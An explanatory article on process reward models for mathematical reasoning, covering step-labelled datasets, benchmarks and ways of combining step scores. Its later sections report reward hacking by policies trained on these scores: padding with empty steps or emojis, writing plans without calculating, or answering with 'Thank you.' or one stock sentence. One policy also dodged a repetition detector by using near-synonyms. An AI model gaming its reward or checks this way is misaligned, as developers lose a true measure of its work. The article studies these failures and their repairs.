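The paper's best-known result is a fall in the second kind of error from 14.0 to 3.4 percent. The 14.0 percent comes from earlier work on PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model prompted with a few examples. The 3.4 percent comes from DeepMind's policy after further training on the solutions that an ORM ranked highest, with an ORM also ranking the final output. The two systems therefore differ in base model and training as well as scorer. Ranking alone accounts for most of the improvement in the table, and the extra training lowered the ORM's figure only from 4.4 to 3.4 percent.

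The difference between the PRM and the ORM is within the annotators' disagreement, so these data don't show which is better. If an error counts only when both annotators marked it, the error rate is 0.5 percent for the PRM, 0.6 percent for the ORM and 4.8 percent for majority voting. If one annotator is enough, the rates are 6.5, 8.3 and 18.0 percent. Both learned scorers clearly beat majority voting.

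Surprisingly, the ORM's step-by-step predictions agreed more often with the human step labels (85 percent) than with the final-answer labels (77 percent), even though it had learned only from final answers. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a bad step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

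The PRM scores were also useful for deciding when not to answer. Withholding the 30 percent of answers with the lowest scores cut the final-answer error rate from 14.1 to 2.7 percent.

### The PRM800K labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2024, first released in 2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human labels. They fine-tuned the policy, the ORM and the PRM from GPT-4 and used MATH, a set of competition problems. They deliberately did no reinforcement learning, so there was no training scorer. The ORM or PRM was the selection scorer, and an answer key was the evaluation scorer.

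Annotators labeled each step positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative step. A positive step is correct and makes progress, and a negative step is wrong or unreasonable. The neutral label covers ambiguous cases, such as a valid step that is subtly misleading or a poor suggestion. Annotators could see the correct final answer but no worked solution, because that might have biased them toward one method.

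The researchers learned little from labels on solutions with obvious mistakes, so in each of ten rounds they sampled many solutions, ranked them with the current PRM, and sent annotators the highest-ranked ones with wrong answers. Each of these must have contained at least one error that the PRM had not penalized enough. The researchers then retrained the PRM on all the labels collected so far. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

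Because of this selection, only about 14 percent of the solutions in PRM800K reach the correct answer. The dataset therefore contains relatively few solutions like the garden one, which has a false step but the right answer. The researchers also moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into the training set and evaluated on the remaining 500, which later papers call MATH-500.

### Combining step scores

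To rank whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores. If $p_t$ is the probability that step $t$ is correct given that all earlier steps are, then the probability that a solution with $T$ steps contains no error is

$$P(\text{all steps correct})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t .$$

The PRM800K labels fit this formula well because labeling stops at the first negative step. The PRM is therefore trained only on steps with no negative step before them, so its score estimates the conditional probability in the formula.

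Multiplying the step scores penalizes long solutions, however. A solution with twenty steps scored 0.98 each has a product of 0.67. A solution with four such steps and a doubtful one scored 0.85 has a product of 0.78, so it ranks higher. Taking the minimum reverses the order, since the lowest scores are 0.98 and 0.85. In practice the choice made little difference. Accuracy was between 77.4 and 78.2 percent with either the product or the minimum, whether neutral steps were counted as positive or negative.

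The right way to combine step scores depends on what the labels record. Uesato and colleagues labeled whether all the steps *so far* were correct, so the last score already covers the whole solution. Rollout labels estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from a given point, and Zhang and colleagues argue for using the last score there too. Suppose a scorer trained on rollouts gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.95 to a solution that starts badly but recovers, and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 to another. The last score favours the first solution. The product (0.095 against 0.12) and the minimum (0.2 against 0.4) favour the second, even though its estimated chance of success fell with every step.

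The evidence for this argument is mixed. Zhang and colleagues report that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, and that the product and minimum worked better for PRMs trained on labels from people or a language-model judge. But in their detailed results, the last score was no better than the product for three public PRMs trained on rollouts. Average best-of-8 accuracy was 64.1 percent with the last score and 64.2 percent with the product for the first PRM, 63.9 and 64.2 for the second, and 63.1 and 64.9 for the third.

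### Accuracy with up to 1,860 candidates

Lightman and colleagues sampled 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 test problems. Given all 1,860, the PRM selected a right answer for 78.2 percent of the problems, the ORM for 72.4 percent, and majority voting for 69.6 percent. The PRM was ahead at every pool size, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. Combining the PRM's scores with a weighted vote did not noticeably improve the results.

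Larger pools of candidates exposed errors in the ORM. On the easiest fifth of the problems, its accuracy fell slightly as candidates were added, while the PRM's did not. The PRM also rated some wrong solutions highly. In one, the policy wrote that a sequence repeated every 12 terms when it repeated every 10, and in another it missed a factor of two in a count.

The PRM also did best on 234 questions that the models could not have seen in pretraining, taken from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics. With 100 candidates per question, it selected a correct answer 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for the ORM and 61.3 percent for majority voting. On the calculus questions, the ORM scored 68.9 percent, lower than majority voting at 80.0 percent.

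These accuracies are from 2023 and are now out of date because of newer models. The comparison between scorers remains more relevant, but it concerns only final answers. Unlike Uesato and colleagues, the OpenAI team did not have people check the steps of the selected solutions, so the 78.2 percent figure does not show how many false steps there were in solutions that reached the right answer.

### A large PRM as the annotator

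The two scorers were also trained on different solutions, which further weakened the comparison. The ORM's training set, 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, was much larger than PRM800K and did not share its emphasis on convincing mistakes. Matching the training sets would have required many more human labels, so Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM to label solutions for training smaller models, which had about 200 times less pretraining compute.

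They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small policy and labeled the same solutions in three ways:

- The large PRM labeled each step up to the first one it judged wrong. A step counted as wrong if the PRM put the chance of a negative label above 20 percent.
- The large PRM labeled only the whole solution, as correct if every step passed.
- The answer key labeled the whole solution.

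They trained small scorers on each set of labels and compared them by best-of-500 accuracy. Step labels gave the best scorers at every dataset size. Since the solutions were the same for each set of labels, this advantage measures the value of knowing *where* an error is. Among the scorers trained on whole-solution labels, those that learned from the large PRM beat those that learned from the answer key, probably because the large PRM can reject solutions like the garden example, which the key labels as correct.

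The set-up resembles the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues, except that the large PRM supplied only the training labels, and the results were checked against the answer key. An error that the small scorers learned from the large PRM could therefore lower their measured accuracy but not inflate it.

Lightman and colleagues used the same arrangement to test the strategy of labeling convincing mistakes. They estimate that it made each label about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly selected solutions. Retraining the model that chose the solutions, as they had done while collecting PRM800K, was unstable in the small experiment and gave no further benefit. They could not afford to test the retraining at full scale.

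They also use the experiment to explain why DeepMind had found so little difference between PRMs and ORMs. In their own data too, the two performed about equally well when there were few step labels and many final-answer labels. The PRM's advantage appeared as the number of step labels grew.

### Why best-of-N is a poor test of step checking

After PRM800K, researchers usually judged a new PRM by its best-of-N accuracy, even though a PRM can do well on that test without checking steps.

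Suppose a policy generates eight solutions to a hard problem. One reaches the right answer through a false step, and the other seven have wrong answers. A scorer that is good at predicting whether a solution's answer is correct picks the one with the right answer, and the answer key counts this as a success. A perfect step checker finds an error in all eight. If it then has to choose at random, it picks the solution with the right answer one time in eight. Finding errors in solutions with wrong answers improves best-of-N accuracy, but finding them in solutions with right answers never does and sometimes lowers it.

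How much this matters depends on how often right answers come with wrong steps. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this on four sets of problems, using solutions from 12 open models. Annotators found a wrong step in 3.5 percent of solutions with right answers on GSM8K, 18.8 percent on MATH, 32.2 percent on OlympiadBench and 51.8 percent on Omni-MATH. The last two sets consist largely of olympiad-level problems. The low figure for GSM8K supports the DeepMind team's suspicion that final-answer labels are unusually informative about steps on that dataset.

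ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions, including solutions without errors, which the scorer must recognize as correct. Steps after the first error don't count, because it is unclear whether a valid deduction from a false premise is correct. Three to five annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics examined each solution, and the researchers kept it only if three agreed. They discarded about 30 percent, so the benchmark may underrepresent the hardest cases. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the remaining labels may be wrong.

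A scorer's F1 score is the harmonic mean, $2ab/(a+b)$, of its accuracy $a$ on flawed solutions and its accuracy $b$ on sound ones, so a scorer can't do well by approving everything. One PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd rollout labels passed 95 percent of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but located the error in only 4 percent of the flawed ones. Its F1 was 7.7, although the ordinary average of the two accuracies would have been almost 50.

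Zhang and colleagues, some of whom helped build ProcessBench, also ran both tests on a range of finished scorers. A perfect selector would have reached 74.7 percent on best-of-8.

| Scorer | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 64.2 | 31.5 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 64.8 | 42.1 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K, 7B | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math PRM, 7B | 67.6 | 73.5 |
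| Qwen2.5-Math ORM, 72B | 68.9 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math PRM, 72B | 69.3 | 78.3 |

The clearest comparison is between the two 72-billion-parameter scorers, which are nearly equal at selecting answers, although the PRM's F1 is twice the ORM's. A developer who saw only the first column would not know that the PRM is much better at finding errors. The tests agree in some respects, since the Qwen PRMs lead both columns for their size. But the first three PRMs differ by up to 25 points on ProcessBench and by less than one point on best-of-8.

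Zhang and colleagues also looked at which step received the lowest score, since a single low score can decide a solution's rank under the product or the minimum. For four public PRMs, the lowest score fell on the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40 percent of solutions, so these PRMs were behaving much like ORMs. The researchers attribute this to developers tuning PRMs for best-of-N accuracy. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training otherwise identical PRMs with and without such tuning. Rollout labels could produce some of the same pattern without any tuning, because near the end of a solution they mostly reflect whether its answer is correct.

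To train their own PRMs, they labeled steps with both rollouts and a 72-billion-parameter language-model judge, and kept a solution only if the two methods agreed on where the first error was. In a trial on 860,000 solutions, this filter kept about 40 percent. A PRM trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels. The finished 7-billion-parameter PRM found the wrong step in 53.9 percent of the flawed solutions with right answers, compared with 38.2 percent for the one trained on PRM800K. The 72-billion-parameter version found 58.1 percent.

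A PRM can also guide a solution while the policy is writing it, by choosing among several candidates for the next step, but this helped less than one might expect. Uesato and colleagues found in early experiments that it gave slightly more wrong answers than ranking complete solutions. When Zhang and colleagues had their larger PRM choose among eight candidates at each step, accuracy was 66.6 percent, against 66.5 percent when the ORM chose among eight complete solutions. They point out that a correct step may not lead to a solution, so a prediction of eventual success could be more useful for this kind of search. Rollout labels may therefore suit it better, even though they are a poor guide to validity.

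### PRMs that write out their checks

In the first ProcessBench results, from late 2024, models that reason before they judge did better than PRMs. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model with no special training as a step scorer, had an F1 of 87.9, compared with 56.5 for the best PRM tested. A conventional PRM reads a step and immediately outputs a number. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes an alternative, the *generative* PRM, which writes an analysis of the step and bases its verdict on that.

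Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) showed in *Process Reward Models That Think* that such a scorer needs few human labels. Their model, ThinkPRM, starts from an existing reasoning model. Without further training, reasoning models were unreliable judges. Small changes in the instructions could shift F1 by 3 or 4 points, and the models sometimes solved the problem afresh instead of checking the solution, or repeated themselves until they reached the output limit.

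To correct this, the researchers had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, write critiques of solutions from PRM800K. They kept a critique only if it was reasonably short, followed the required format, and agreed with the human label on every step. They fine-tuned ThinkPRM on 1,000 of these critiques, which use about 8,000 step labels, or roughly 1 percent of PRM800K. To score a solution, ThinkPRM writes a critique, and the researchers then append the question "Is the solution correct?" The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This scores the whole solution at once, so there are no step scores to combine.

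On ProcessBench, ThinkPRM beat conventional PRMs trained on about 100 times as many labels by up to 8 F1 points. In best-of-N selection on mathematics problems, it matched or beat a conventional PRM built from the same base model and trained on all of PRM800K. It also led on subjects outside its training data, by 8 percent on graduate-level physics questions and 4.5 percent on programming problems. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM also did poorly on the programming problems, despite its strong ProcessBench result. These test sets are small, with 86 physics questions and 200 programming problems, so the physics lead amounts to at most seven questions.

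Another experiment supports using step labels. Khalifa and colleagues built a second training set by keeping critiques whose final verdict matched the answer key, even if their verdicts on individual steps were wrong. This set had 128,000 critiques, while the set checked against human step labels had 65,000. The scorer trained on the larger set was substantially worse at guiding a search for solutions than the one trained on the smaller set.

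ThinkPRM takes more compute to run than a conventional PRM, and its scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1, which makes them less useful for ordering good candidates. Averaging the scores from several critiques may help, and using four critiques per solution raised accuracy in guided search by more than 5 points. Khalifa and colleagues also found that after ThinkPRM judges one step wrong, it is more likely to reject the steps that follow. ProcessBench would not reveal this, since it counts only the first error.

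### Step scoring in 2026

Good step labels still matter. In a ProcessBench comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a Qwen2.5-Math PRM from January 2025 still had the highest overall score, which the paper attributes to the model's large supply of step labels. The paper's new training method beat that model by 4.2 percent on the MATH problems. A PRM trained on pseudo-labels, a cheap substitute for step annotation, scored very low.

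PRMBench, which *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) surveys, is a more detailed test that labels each step with specific types of error. Language models inserted the errors and people verified them, whereas the errors in ProcessBench arose in models' own solutions. Inserted errors allow finer diagnosis, but they may not resemble the mistakes that a policy makes on its own.

*PRO-Step* (2026) observes that most PRM research still concerns formal reasoning, and it extends step scoring to systems that look up documents while they reason. In these systems, a step must be logically valid and supported by the retrieved text. *BioPRM* (2026) applies step scoring to biology laboratory protocols, giving a verdict on every step, a type for each error, and a separate verdict on the whole protocol. Some developers have the policy rank its own solutions instead of building a separate scorer. Others use a PRM's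 scores as the training reward, although *VeriGate* (2026) cautions against relying on them as the main signal.

Written proofs are a harder case because they have no final answer to compare with a key. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a scorer that reads proofs in ordinary language. If the formal version means the same as the written one, each label records whether a step is valid, not whether it leads to success. Lean can supply these labels in large numbers without human annotators.

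## Reinforcement learning on step scores: repetition and its repairs

Researchers validated most early PRMs by using them to rank solutions from a fixed policy. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang et al.) also used its PRM as the training reward, scoring the policy at the end of each step, and the policy's accuracy on GSM8K rose by about six points. Other groups then tried PRMs as training rewards and often saw accuracy fall, sometimes well below the policy's starting level.

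### A return of 146

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small policy, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, with several combinations of rewards. They built their PRM by the *Math-Shepherd* recipe, with a 7-billion-parameter completer and hard labels. (The lead author is a different Gao from the Gao who measured overoptimization in 2022.)

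The training procedure was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. It trains a second network to predict the rewards still to come and uses the prediction as the baseline for comparison. For a solution with $K$ steps and PRM scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$, the total reward, or *return*, was

$$5\,C+\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k ,$$

where $C$ is 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. A separate KL penalty discouraged drift from the starting policy.

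PRM scores lie between 0 and 1, so every extra step adds to the return, however useless it is. The policy therefore learned to write more and more steps. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it began with bare phrases such as "Understand pattern", which the PRM scored at 0.98, and "Solve", which got 0.93. Later steps included a single emoji (0.20) and single words such as "ready" (0.12) and "nothing" (0.13). The return for this solution reached 146.42, which takes at least 147 steps because no step can score more than 1.

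The return alone would have suggested spectacular progress. An answer key on the MATH test problems was the evaluation scorer, and it showed the reverse:

| Training reward | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90 |
| Answer key | 30.58 |
| Answer key and ORM | 30.57 |
| Answer key and PRM, scores summed | 11.16 |
| Answer key and PRM, scores normalized, then summed | 12.36 |
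| Answer key and PRM, with both repairs | 31.44 |

The 11.16 is the accuracy after the first of five planned passes through the training problems. Gao, Xu and colleagues report this early figure because later ones were worse. The policy deteriorated even though the reward included the answer key throughout this run. The ORM neither hurt nor helped, probably because it only estimates whether an answer is correct, which the key already determines.

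The run with normalized scores followed the method of *DeepSeekMath*, in which a process reward had done better than an outcome reward. In this run, accuracy was still 29.66 percent after two passes but fell to 12.36 percent after five. A developer who stopped early would have seen little wrong, which may partly explain why some groups report gains from PRM training and others report collapse.

The researchers confirmed the cause by manually padding a sound solution, either adding empty steps such as "Step done." or repeating one of its middle steps. The padded versions received far higher returns than the original. Neither applying a fixed penalty per step nor dividing the scores by the number of steps reliably solved the problem, because some padded solutions still received higher returns than the original with either remedy.

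### Clip and Delta

Gao, Xu and colleagues propose two repairs that leave the PRM alone and change only how its scores become rewards. *Clip* picks a threshold $\eta$ and replaces each score with

$$r_k^{\text{clip}}=\min(r_k-\eta,\;0).$$

A step that scores above the threshold now gets a reward of 0, and a step that scores below it gets a negative reward. Since no step has a positive reward, adding steps can't raise the total.

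*Delta* rewards each step with the difference between its own score and the next one:

$$r_k^{\text{delta}}=\begin{cases} r_k-r_{k+1} & k<K-1\\ r_{K-1} & k=K-1\\ 0 & k=K.\end{cases}$$

The last step gets nothing from the PRM because the answer key already covers it. When we add these rewards up, each score after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$(r_1-r_2)+(r_2-r_3)+\dots+(r_{K-2}-r_{K-1})+r_{K-1}=r_1 .$$

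The total is the first step's score, at most 1, for a solution of any length.

We compare the rules on a five-step solution with scores 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93. We pad it to fifty steps with either 45 empty steps that score 0.15 each or 45 copies of a sound step that score 0.95 each. The Clip threshold is 0.9, and all these values are illustrative.

| Solution | Sum | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
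| Five steps | 4.78 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Fifty steps, 45 of them empty | 11.53 | −33.75 | 0.98 |
| Fifty steps, 45 of them copies | 47.53 | 0 | 0.98 |

Under the plain sum, the 45 empty steps add 6.75 to the total, more than the 5 points for a right answer. A padded solution with a wrong answer (11.53) therefore scores higher than the short one with a right answer (9.78). The copies add far more than the empty steps because the PRM correctly scores them as free of errors. Under Clip, the empty steps greatly reduce the total and the copies add nothing. Under Delta, neither kind of padding adds anything.

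Clip and Delta also differ in how they credit individual steps. PPO credits a step with all the rewards from that step onward, so under Clip the sound first step of the solution with empty padding gets −33.75 because of later steps. Under Delta, the same cancellation that shortens the total leaves step $k$ with its own score $r_k$, so an empty step still gets a small positive credit of 0.15 before PPO subtracts its baseline. Applying Clip and then Delta gives the most sensible credit. Sound steps get 0, and each empty step except the last gets −0.75.

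The results fit this reasoning, though the differences are small. Clip alone reached 30.30 percent on MATH, Delta alone 30.68, and the two together 31.44, compared with 30.58 for the answer key alone. Across all six trained policies, adding the repaired PRM to the answer key changed accuracy by between −0.42 and +0.86 points when the policy always wrote its most probable next token. With random sampling, the gains were between 0.4 and 1.8 points. The repairs prevented the collapse, but the repaired PRM added little to the accuracy achieved with the answer key alone.

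### Valuing a solution by its worst step

Developers usually test a PRM by ranking solutions by the minimum or the product of their step scores, but these runs trained on the sum. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, see this mismatch as the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs.

Their method, PURE, brings the minimum into training. Let step $w$ be the one with the lowest score. The value of step $t$ in a solution with $n$ steps is

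$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t\le w\\ 0 & t>w.\end{cases}$$

The steps up to and including the worst one share the blame, because they led to it, and the steps after it count for nothing. In this method a wrong step can have a negative score. An illustrative solution with one mistake shows the effect:

| Step | PRM score | Sum from here onward | PURE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.7 |
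| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.7 |
| 3 (wrong) | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Summing the scores strongly favours the steps before the mistake and barely discourages the mistake, because the good score after it offsets most of the loss. Under PURE, no step gets a positive value. Grading a wrong answer against an answer key would have a similar effect, except that it would also penalize step 4.

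In practice, Cheng and colleagues keep the usual summing code and reweight the scores first. Each score is multiplied by

$$\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}},$$

which at a low temperature $T$ (they use 0.1) puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. In the example, the wrong step has more than 99.9 percent of it.

The PRM, trained on PRM800K, did well on the usual tests. Its ProcessBench F1 was 57.5, slightly above the best PRM in the benchmark's original comparison. When used to rank 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, it reached 62.6 percent, compared with 57.4 for majority voting. But training on the sum of its scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the policy averaged about 30 percent on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5 before training. Training on the minimum of the same PRM's scores stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

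The researchers then compared three sources of reward on about 8,000 problems: the PRM alone, the answer key alone, and the PRM with an answer key for a random tenth of the problems. The table gives average accuracy (%) on the five benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | PRM only | Answer key only | PRM and 10% of the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
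| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

With the PRM, the policy needed only about 30 percent as many training steps to match the MATH-500 accuracy it reached when trained with the answer key. The mixed reward led on all three models, but its largest lead, five points over the answer key for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is somewhat less convincing because nearly all of it comes from AMC23, which has only 40 problems. The mixed reward scored 82.5 there and the answer key 60.0, a difference of nine problems.

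The figures for the PRM alone also depend on when training stopped. Cheng and colleagues report the best version saved during each run, and every run with only the PRM ended in reward hacking. In one run, hacking began at step 270, when the PRM's reward rose while accuracy fell sharply. They could see the fall because they logged whether answers matched the answer key, although they didn't train on those results. A developer without an answer key would have seen only the rising reward.

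The policies found different exploits as the researchers changed the rule:

- With summed scores, the policy planned and never calculated. In one response to a trigonometry problem, it described seven steps, including which identities to apply, and put no numbers into any of them. The PRM scored planning higher than solving, and the sum magnified the difference.
- With an ill-chosen baseline, which subtracted the group's average reward from every step, long solutions lost more than short ones. The PRM's software split solutions at blank lines, so the policy stopped writing blank lines, and a whole solution counted as a single step.
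- With the minimum and a better baseline, the policy eventually wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The PRM reads from left to right and scores each step without knowing whether anything follows, and a polite remark contains no mathematical error.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that a PRM might catch the last of these if it wrote out an analysis before its verdict, but they did not test this.

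Adding the answer key helped, but training could still collapse. When the researchers doubled the weight of the PRM's rewards, a run that also used the key collapsed at step 365. Four steps earlier, the policy had begun producing very long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, so they matched the key. Marking such solutions as wrong helped little, because the repetition detector checked for identical text and the policy switched to repeating itself in near-synonyms.

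The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) also attributes the problem to adding up imperfect scores, which amplifies their errors. PURE removes that amplification, so the problem that remains at step 270 must have another cause.

### DeepSeek's objections and PRIME

DeepSeek listed PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts when it described its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) sets out three obstacles to training on a PRM and reports that DeepSeek had reached similar conclusions.

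Steps are hard to define because written reasoning doesn't come divided into them. They are also hard to label, since a wrong step can be useful if it rules out an approach, and even a careful annotator may not know how to mark it. The PRM has to be updated as the policy changes, which means collecting new step labels during training. People are too slow for that, and rollouts require about ten times as many samples as scoring whole solutions. Building a PRM also adds a separate stage of data collection and training before reinforcement learning can begin.

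The PRM has to be updated as the policy changes, because training makes the policy produce more of whatever the PRM wrongly accepts. A frozen PRM therefore loses accuracy. For example, a PRM might reject 95 percent of ordinary wrong solutions but only 10 percent of those written in a certain polished style. If that style grows from 2 to 60 percent of the policy's wrong solutions, the share that the PRM rejects falls from 93 to 44 percent.

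Cui and colleagues designed PRIME to get around all three obstacles. It uses an *implicit* PRM, which is a second copy of the policy's starting model. If $\pi_\phi$ is this copy, which changes during training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original, which doesn't, then the reward for token $y_t$ is

$$r_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the problem and all the tokens so far, and $\beta$ is a constant (0.05 in the experiments). A token has a positive reward if the copy has come to consider it more likely than the original did.

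PRIME needs no step labels to learn these rewards because it trains on their sum over a whole solution, $\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$. It converts this sum to a probability and trains the copy to predict whether the final answer is right, as one would train an ORM. In every round, the policy generates new solutions, and PRIME checks them against the answer key and uses the results to update both the PRM and the policy. The policy's advantage combines the token rewards with the reward from the answer key.

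PRIME raised a model's average score on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks from 28.8 to 41.0 percent in 240 training steps, compared with 36.9 percent for training on the answer key alone. Training on the answer key alone also took 2.5 times as many steps to reach the same training reward.

Cui and colleagues attribute much of this to updating the PRM. They compared a frozen PRM, trained in advance on additional solutions, with PRMs updated during the run. The simplest arrangement gave the best results: the PRM began as a copy of the policy's starting model and learned only from the policy's own solutions. Training the PRM in advance on additional solutions made the results worse.

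PRIME estimates which tokens deserve credit for a right answer, but it does not provide the independent check on reasoning that originally made PRMs attractive. It needs an answer key for every training problem, and the PRM learns only from those keys. The PRM would therefore learn to favour even the tokens of the false step in the garden solution.

That guess may be unreliable. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) objects that the training fits only the total for a finished solution, while PRIME uses the individual terms to reward parts of it. Many different sets of terms add up to the same total, so a PRM could predict final answers well and still assign credit to the wrong tokens.

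### Hacking without a sum

Two experiments from 2026 test whether summing step scores is the only problem with using a PRM as a reward. If it were, a PRM would be safe under any rule that doesn't let step scores accumulate. Both experiments appear in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. Gupta and Joshi conclude that how often an error occurs matters less than whether the policy can learn to trigger it.

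In one of the experiments, reported in *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang used a PRM as an outcome reward model. They multiplied a solution's step scores and gave the product to GRPO as the only reward. A product penalizes long solutions, so padding no longer raises the reward. The PRM was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had led its size class in both best-of-8 selection and ProcessBench.

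The 1.5-billion-parameter policy still collapsed. It scored 31.16 percent on GSM8K, while the same starting model trained on the answer key scored 71.11 percent. On MATH-500, the scores were 14.2 and 39.8 percent. The two GSM8K scores come from separate runs, although the survey's table joins them with an arrow, which makes them look like a fall during training. The wrong solutions that the PRM rated highly were longer and had more steps than those it rated poorly, and certain stock words and formatting kept recurring in them.

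The collapse did not occur with a 7-billion-parameter policy, which scored 92.00 percent on GSM8K with the PRM and 92.33 percent with the answer key. Size may not be the reason, because the researchers also trained the two policies differently. They adjusted all the parameters of the small policy but only a small set of added parameters in the large one, which limits how far the large policy can move from its starting point.

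Their own method uses only the answer key to reward attempts at a problem when the key accepts some and rejects others. When the key rejects all of them, GRPO would normally learn nothing, so the method uses the PRM's scores instead. With this rule, even the product reward gave 71.0 percent on GSM8K. Liu and colleagues describe a different rule for programming tasks, Posterior-GRPO, in which the reward for reasoning depends on how the finished program runs.

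Agrawal and colleagues also used a second PRM, the one from *Math-Shepherd*, to evaluate the trained policies. The policy trained on the product averaged 0.51 under the Qwen PRM it had trained on and 0.03 under the *Math-Shepherd* PRM. The policy trained with their full method averaged 0.20 and 0.14. This is strong evidence that the product policy had learned to get high scores from the Qwen PRM in particular. They also take the results as evidence that their method improves reasoning, but that is harder to accept because both policies answered fewer than 2 percent of these problems correctly.

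In the other experiment, reported in *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, a hard American school competition. In one run, the reward was the last step's score from a PRM by the Chinese company Skywork. This PRM estimates the chance of eventual success. In the other run, the reward was the lowest step score from the same Qwen PRM that Agrawal and colleagues used.

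With the Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 percent. To find out what the policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues had it solve problems from the following year's competition. They then had a language model reword its solutions without changing the mathematics, and scored both versions:

| Solutions | Average PRM score |
|---|---|
| From the policy before training | 0.246 |
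| From the trained policy | 0.641 |
| From the trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43 percent. If the gain had come from better mathematics, rewording should not have reduced it.

The 43 percent is better read as a lower estimate of how much of the gain was spurious. The remaining 57 percent should not be credited to better reasoning, because accuracy had barely moved and rewording changes phrases and sentence structure but may preserve other features that a PRM overrates, such as a long series of confident steps.

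In an earlier test, Tiwari and colleagues applied the same kind of rewording to ordinary solutions from ProcessBench, and it lowered the scores from a larger version of the Skywork PRM by only 0.02 on average. The comparison isn't exact because the PRMs differ in size, but a developer who ran only the earlier test would have concluded that the PRM was insensitive to style.

With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had come to answer every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Before training, the researchers had also used this PRM's gradients to search for strings of tokens that would raise its scores on flawed solutions. The search failed, and they suggested that taking the minimum step score protected the PRM. During reinforcement learning, the policy got around the minimum by writing only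 one harmless sentence.

These problems were so hard for a policy this small that it had almost no chance of earning reward by solving them. The experiment therefore shows what a policy does when exploiting the scorer is nearly its only option. On easier problems, the policy would have had a better chance of earning reward by learning to solve them.

### The scorer or the rule

A hypothetical PRM that gives 1 to every valid step and 0 to every invalid one, without error, helps separate faults in the scorer from faults in the rule that combines its scores. If training sums the scores, a policy can write "2 + 2 = 4" a hundred times and get 100. The fault lies entirely in the rule, so improving the scorer would not help. If training takes the minimum or the product instead, the policy can write one true but useless sentence and get a perfect 1. That score correctly shows that the solution contains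 no error, but the developer wanted to know whether it solves the problem.

The collapse into one stock sentence under the Qwen PRM is mostly of this kind, and so are the thank-you notes that PURE's policies generated. The PRM is also partly to blame, because its scores depended little on the question. When Tiwari and colleagues deleted the question and kept only the solution, the scores dropped by just 0.07 on average.

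The Skywork result is a scorer error. The PRM is meant to estimate the chance of success, but it gave scores above 0.8 to solutions that were almost never right. Only the last score was used, so the rule for combining scores cannot explain the error.

In the experiment by Gao, Xu and colleagues, both faults were present, but the rule caused most of the damage. The score of 0.15 for an emoji was a small error that would hardly matter in ranking, but summing the scores let the policy collect it over a hundred times. Changing the rule while keeping the PRM raised accuracy from 11.16 to 31.44 percent. Cheng and colleagues likewise delayed collapse from step 25 to step 270 without changing the scorer.

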